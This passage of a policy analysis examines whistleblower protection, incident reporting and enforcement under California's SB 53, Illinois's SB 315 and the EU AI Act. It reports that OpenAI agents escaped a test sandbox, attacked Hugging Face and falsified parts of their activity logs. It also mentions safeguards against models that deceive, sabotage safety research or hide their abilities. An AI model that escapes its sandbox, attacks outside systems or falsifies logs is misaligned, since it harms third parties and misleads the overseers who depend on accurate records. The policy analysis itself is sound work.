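The argument is much weaker for an evaluator the company has invited in, who has usually signed a confidentiality agreement and knows enough to judge the information. A legislature could protect employees who give evaluators information relevant to the agreed investigation and leave all other disclosures to outsiders unprotected. Korbak's case would then depend on whether his messages were about the subject of METR's inquiry, which a judge could decide from the evidence.

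The researchers might instead argue that OpenAI really dismissed them for raising concerns inside the company. California's general law protects employees who internally report a suspected violation, even when reporting is part of their job. If the researchers showed that such a report contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Proof of a serious leak would probably be enough.

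The three would first need a report that qualifies for protection. A researcher who told a manager that OpenAI had broken its own published framework would have a good claim. One who argued that the company should keep its models easy to monitor, or slow down, might only have disagreed with company policy. The three may well have been covered employees under SB 53, but raising a general worry like that would probably not count as reporting a specific and substantial danger.

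Federal law would probably add little protection. Nothing public suggests that the researchers reported a securities violation to the SEC. Labour law protects many employees who act together over their working conditions, sometimes when they speak to outsiders, but a model's danger to the public is not obviously a working condition.

Grassley's bill would not protect disclosures to METR or Redwood either. It might have helped Aschenbrenner, because it covers internal reports of serious security lapses.

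### Reporting channels and the people who avoid them

A law that requires companies to have a reporting channel does little for employees who do not know or trust it. The July 2025 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that only one of the seven companies it graded, OpenAI, had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after the scandal over its exit agreements. California's law now requires developers to have an anonymous channel but not to publish their policies.

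Publishing a whistleblowing policy lets outsiders check who may use a reporting channel, who reads the reports and whether former staff qualify, but not whether managers follow the policy. For example, OpenAI had the most open policy in 2025, yet its dismissals caused the largest disputes in 2026.

No one seems to have published a representative survey of whether staff at the frontier developers know how to report a danger and would feel safe doing so. The indirect evidence is mixed. The thousand signatures on the July letter suggest that many employees felt able to criticise the industry as a group. In October the three researchers wrote that communications about their dismissal were making current OpenAI staff "afraid to speak". They had heard from former colleagues, but they also had an interest in making that claim. An anonymous survey repeated every six months by someone other than the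 employer could detect whether staff were becoming more afraid to speak.

Staff who talk to an outside assessor instead face limits too. Mowshowitz notes that Apollo Research, one of OpenAI's four new assessors, cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may tell readers that it refused. This protects the company against rumours, but if an employee's only evidence is what they saw, Apollo could not publish it without OpenAI's confirmation.

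Some employees resign instead of using any of these channels. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could escape human control. US lawmakers responded by calling for new rules, according to BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026). The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of New York's city council then asked him to testify.

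Coxon's general warning reached far more people than the specific warning two OpenAI employees gave their managers before the breach. He did not need protection from being fired, and he could explain his fears without revealing a secret. But someone who resigns can no longer see what the company does, and a warning without confidential evidence is easy to dismiss as one person's opinion.

### Successes that nobody sees

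Public cases cannot show how often whistleblowing works inside AI companies. Suppose staff at one developer raise 200 safety concerns in a year. Managers fix 150 real problems, correctly reject 40 mistaken reports and wrongly ignore 10. If three of the ignored employees go to the press, the public sees three failures and no successes, although the company handled 95% of the concerns properly. At a second developer, frightened staff raise only 20 concerns and one person goes to the press. The second developer gets less bad publicity, but it is probably more dangerous because its staff are afraid to report problems.

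*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed more than a million internal reports by employees of US public companies, using data from a firm that runs whistleblowing hotlines. An increase of one standard deviation in a company's hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlements over three years. This may simply be because staff at well-run companies are more willing to report, but the result suggests that a large number of internal reports is usually a good sign.

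The AI cases support narrower conclusions. The warnings before the Hugging Face breach, if the reports are accurate, show that a serious concern can reach executives and change too little. The dismissals show that the law does not cover a kind of disclosure that safety researchers now make as part of their work. They do not show that OpenAI punishes dissent, because the company has not made public its evidence of misconduct by the employees it dismissed. They also provide almost no evidence about Google, Meta or xAI, where a lack of public disputes could mean either that the company is well managed or that employees are staying silent.

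California's annual summaries of covered employees' reports, which begin in 2027, will have the same ambiguity if they contain only a few cases. An auditor could learn more by taking a random sample of the concerns staff raised internally and checking what managers did about each one. Illinois's law does not explicitly require auditors to do this.

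## Who enforces these duties, and are the penalties large enough?

Only the state's attorney general can seek fines under the AI laws of California and Illinois, even when an auditor or employee uncovers the violation. Both laws cap the fine for each violation at a few million dollars or less, which is very little for the companies concerned. In the first year of California's law, attorneys general who publicly pursued AI developers relied mostly on older statutes.

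### From a skipped test to a fine

Suppose again that a large developer skips the biological-weapons test it promised in its framework. California requires no audit, so the state would most likely hear of this from an employee, or from outsiders who compared the framework with the new model's safety report. In Illinois, where annual audits start in 2028, the auditor might find the omission, and the developer would have 30 days to send the state a redacted copy of the audit report.

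The attorney general then decides whether to investigate and, if the evidence is strong enough, sues. To win, the state must show that the company is a large frontier developer, that its framework promised the test, and that the company did not run it. The state does not have to prove that anyone was hurt. A case about a false statement is harder to win, because the company has a defence if it spoke in good faith and its statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

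Fines depend on the severity of the violation. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The text from the Illinois General Assembly sets a maximum of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Illinois attorney general can seek these fines. Private parties, such as citizens' groups or injured customers, cannot sue under the Act, but they keep any other legal claims they have, such as negligence.

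An employee whom the company punishes for reporting the skipped test can sue without waiting for the attorney general. In California, SB 53 lets covered employees ask a judge for a protective order during the case and recover their legal fees if they win. In Illinois, the employee would have to sue under the general Whistleblower Act. Dismissing an employee could cost the company more than the fine for skipping the test. For example, if a court awarded an engineer $250,000 for lost salary and $1 million for lost shares, the total would exceed California's maximum fine. But winning a lawsuit over the dismissal would not make the company run the test.

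### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it takes in $1 million about every eight minutes and $3 million about every 23 minutes. Even the $10 million maximum in an earlier draft of SB 53 would have equalled less than 80 minutes of revenue.

The fine also looks small compared with what a developer can save through a violation. In the earlier examples, a set of safety tests cost $5 million and each day of delay cost $10 million.

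The total could rise if a court found many violations, but the laws don't make clear how to count them. Suppose a developer releases ten models without the promised test. The maximum penalty is $10 million in California and $28 million in Illinois if each release is a separate violation, but $1 million in either state if a judge treats all ten as one failure to follow the framework. Counting each day separately would produce far larger sums. However, Illinois legislators wrote a daily penalty, of $1,000, only for large developers that fail to keep a current disclosure statement on file with the state, which suggests that they did not intend daily fines for other violations.

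The European Union's fines are on a different scale. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue (about eleven days' worth) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Attorney general, through the courts | Attorney general, through the courts | European Commission |
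| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Maximum for a first violation by a developer with $20 billion in revenue | $1 million | $1 million | $600 million |

The Commission can also demand documents, test models, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Losing European customers for several months could cost a large developer more than any American fine. The AI Office, which does this work for the Commission, gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. It is unclear whether the office has used them against a frontier developer. Requests for documents can stay confidential, and large cases take time. The Commission opened its first formal case under the Digital Services Act, against the social network X,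 in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes a complaint by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its framework. At that level, the framework required extra safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards.

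OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. It said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, so it had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said he did not find the wording ambiguous.

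The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public case over the model appears to have followed. A judge would have had to decide what the framework meant before deciding whether OpenAI broke it. That is difficult when the company wrote the promise, interpreted it and ran the tests that determined whether it applied. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. Legislators could adopt the same rule for frameworks, which would give developers a reason to write clearly, though it might also lead them to promise less.

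A bill analysis for the California Assembly notes that SB 53 prescribes no particular standards for what companies disclose. An attorney general cannot enforce a promise that a company has removed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute recently found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain danger lines.

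### A breach that nobody had to report

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. At a legislative hearing on August 10, a deputy director at the office said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

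Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as death or injury, and nobody was hurt in the attack. The fourth, a model's deception of its developer, counts only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

In Arnold and Llerena's reading, the law's exclusion for certain tests arguably does not apply, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. This seems better than KQED's reading, that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena consider the last condition the hardest to meet, because the attack caused limited financial damage and came nowhere near killing more than 50 people.

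They were also unsure in July whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. In August, outside investigators reported that agents had falsified parts of their activity logs, which makes it much easier to argue that they had. But the investigators learned this only because OpenAI had invited them in. When an incident might warrant a full investigation, the developer should be able to tell whether it must report the incident without waiting for the results.

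A mandatory report would have contained little anyway, because the state laws require only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain California's reports through records requests, and that companies may withhold trade secrets even from the version that goes to legislators and the governor. The EU's Code of Practice requires much more. According to METR, signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and later analyse its root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures. It is less certain that this covers an attack by a model the company never released.

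SB 53 also gives the state information about unreleased models by requiring large developers to periodically send it a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. But Arnold and Llerena point out that such a duty can encourage a company to make fewer assessments unless the law also sets a minimum standard for them.

One proposal would require reports of the most serious events, such as model theft or a loss of control, even when no harm follows. An agency could update the list of reportable events as it learned which ones matter. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

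The main objection is that a wider definition could overwhelm a small office with reports. A spokesperson for the state office told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident" at an AI company reportable. There could be many reports, since California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Legislators could require prompt notice when agents reach someone else's systems and a quarterly list of incidents that stay inside the company. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack promptly, and officials could look for patterns in the less serious cases.

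### Lawsuits under older laws

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the breach in September. He subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company in mid-November. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the allegation that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

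The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites state unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had already escaped, and that it broke its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims.

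The older laws have advantages for the state because they don't require a critical safety incident and they let a judge order the company to change how it tests models. They can also produce a much larger penalty than SB 53. The maximum fine for unfair competition is only $2,500 per violation, but a court may count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation under the unfair competition law and a related law on false advertising. The state would still have to persuade a court to count each of OpenAI's statements as a violation.

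Other states have also relied on general powers. Fifteen states demanded an explanation from OpenAI in August, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Alabama then opened an investigation under its consumer protection law, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, was also likely to step up an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

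Private groups can also sue under California's unfair competition law, though they cannot collect the state's fines. On November 12, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Their filing, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want a court to halt further development. Such an order would hurt the companies far more than a fine, but judges rarely stop an entire line of business. Private plaintiffs must also show that they lost money or property because of the unfair conduct, which may be difficult for groups worried about a future catastrophe.

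Insurers will probably not be able to cover the worst accidents. The complaint cites a warning in Anthropic's November stock-market filing that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. Preventing such incidents therefore falls largely to officials who can investigate before the harm occurs.

### Who will read the reports?

California's Office of Emergency Services, which normally prepares the state for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, now also receives developers' incident reports and risk summaries. The attorney general brings any lawsuit. Both offices need staff who can tell whether a company has described a dangerous failure as a routine fault.

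California is still recruiting the staff who will enforce these duties. In November 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, 2025). By February 2026 he was building an AI accountability programme (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). The xAI investigation concerned non-consensual sexual images, so the same small staff may have to deal with everyday harms as well as catastrophic risks.

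The November 2026 Carnegie report *Trust but Verify* identifies three early decisions that Singer and colleagues expect to shape how California implements SB 53 for years: which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. These decisions affect one another. If frameworks stay vague, officials will have few clear violations to pursue and will depend more on incident reports. Covering more companies and incidents will leave the same officials less time for each report.

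Singer and colleagues want stronger outside assessment, and they want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They add that the state will need to respond to the new problems that would arise if AI fully automated AI research. One of the report's writers now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which should help.

At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", so a lack of fines is poor evidence of compliance. The state's first annual summary of incidents is due in 2027. If it lists none, that could mean that none happened, that the definition of an incident was too narrow, or that companies didn't report them.

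Illinois has a better way to fund enforcement. Large developers must pay the emergency management agency their shares of its estimated annual cost of administering the Act. The agency would still have to compete with those developers for experts.

Illinois officials will also work mostly from redacted audit reports. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full version. An investigator would know what kind of information was missing but might need a court's help to see it. A law that gave the attorney general the full report from the start would save months.

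### Developers the laws may not reach

The state laws apply fully only to *large* frontier developers. Frontier developers with less revenue must still publish basic information and report critical safety incidents, but the fines in both states apply only to the large ones. This exempts start-ups from the fines, but also any well-funded laboratory that has built a dangerous model and has little revenue yet.

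A company that gets similar abilities from less computing power falls outside the laws. California's Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but the legislature would have to adopt it. The EU starts with a threshold ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and the AI Office can add a model below the threshold or exempt one above it. This makes the EU's rule harder to evade, but perhaps harder for developers to predict.

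Enforcement is harder against developers abroad. A state can sue a foreign company that does business there, but it may be unable to obtain records or collect a fine if the company has no staff or property in the country. If the company releases its model for anyone to download, the state can't recall the copies. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that such releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are close to the American frontier. Officials will learn little about these models from state audits, but the audits can still reduce the risks from the American companies that now lead the field.

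### One national rule or several state laws

Some developers and members of Congress want *federal preemption*, a national law that overrides state laws. This would be simpler for developers, who must now plan for a 15-day reporting deadline in California and 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois, where the laws take effect in January 2027. The benefit is modest, because a company with $500 million in revenue can manage three deadlines. A stronger argument is that the federal government has the intelligence agencies, the weapons experts and the power over foreign trade. Arnold and Llerena, who want state reporting laws to do more, accept that states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy to handle national security.

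The main argument for state laws is that they already exist, while Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Most of the known official action over the Hugging Face breach has come from states, led by Republicans in Alabama and Pennsylvania as well as Democrats in California. States can also try different rules, such as Illinois's audits, before Congress chooses one for the whole country. *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that in December 2025, Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed a suggestion that the Federal Communications Commission might override state AI laws.

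A national law that sets a minimum would bring every state up to one standard and let Illinois keep its audits. Setting a maximum instead would give companies a single rule, but states could not strengthen it if Congress chose a weak one.

The White House has pushed to override state AI laws while offering mostly voluntary arrangements in their place. President Trump issued an executive order against these laws in December 2025, though an executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress to override them. In August the White House and leading companies agreed on a framework that lets the companies submit a model for up to 30 days of government review before release. Nolan reports that the administration does not plan to publish the framework, so the public cannot tell which models it covers. The companies' September commitment to use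 outside evaluators is also voluntary.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan also co-sponsors Obernolte's FRONTIER Act, and she argues that a civilian agency should oversee AI in public. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. The FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

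OpenAI is trying to build a national standard through state laws. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, calls the strategy "reverse federalism", Forkast reports. If California's rules are strict enough and other states copy them, companies may follow them everywhere without an act of Congress. This would produce uniform rules only if the states kept copying one another, but Illinois has already gone further than California on audits.

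Illinois's law offers a compromise that does not require Congress to override state law. A developer may follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's rules if the state's emergency management agency has approved it as equivalent. The federal rules must require incident reports and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. CounselStack reproduces a similar California clause for incident reporting. The FRONTIER Act might not qualify in Illinois as it stands, because its basic audit checks only whether a developer followed its framework, while Illinois also expects a federal substitute to audit incident reporting. If Congress closed that gap, a developer could hire one auditor for both governments. A developer that chose the federal rules and then broke them would still violate the Illinois Act, so the state's attorney general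 could act even if federal officials did not.
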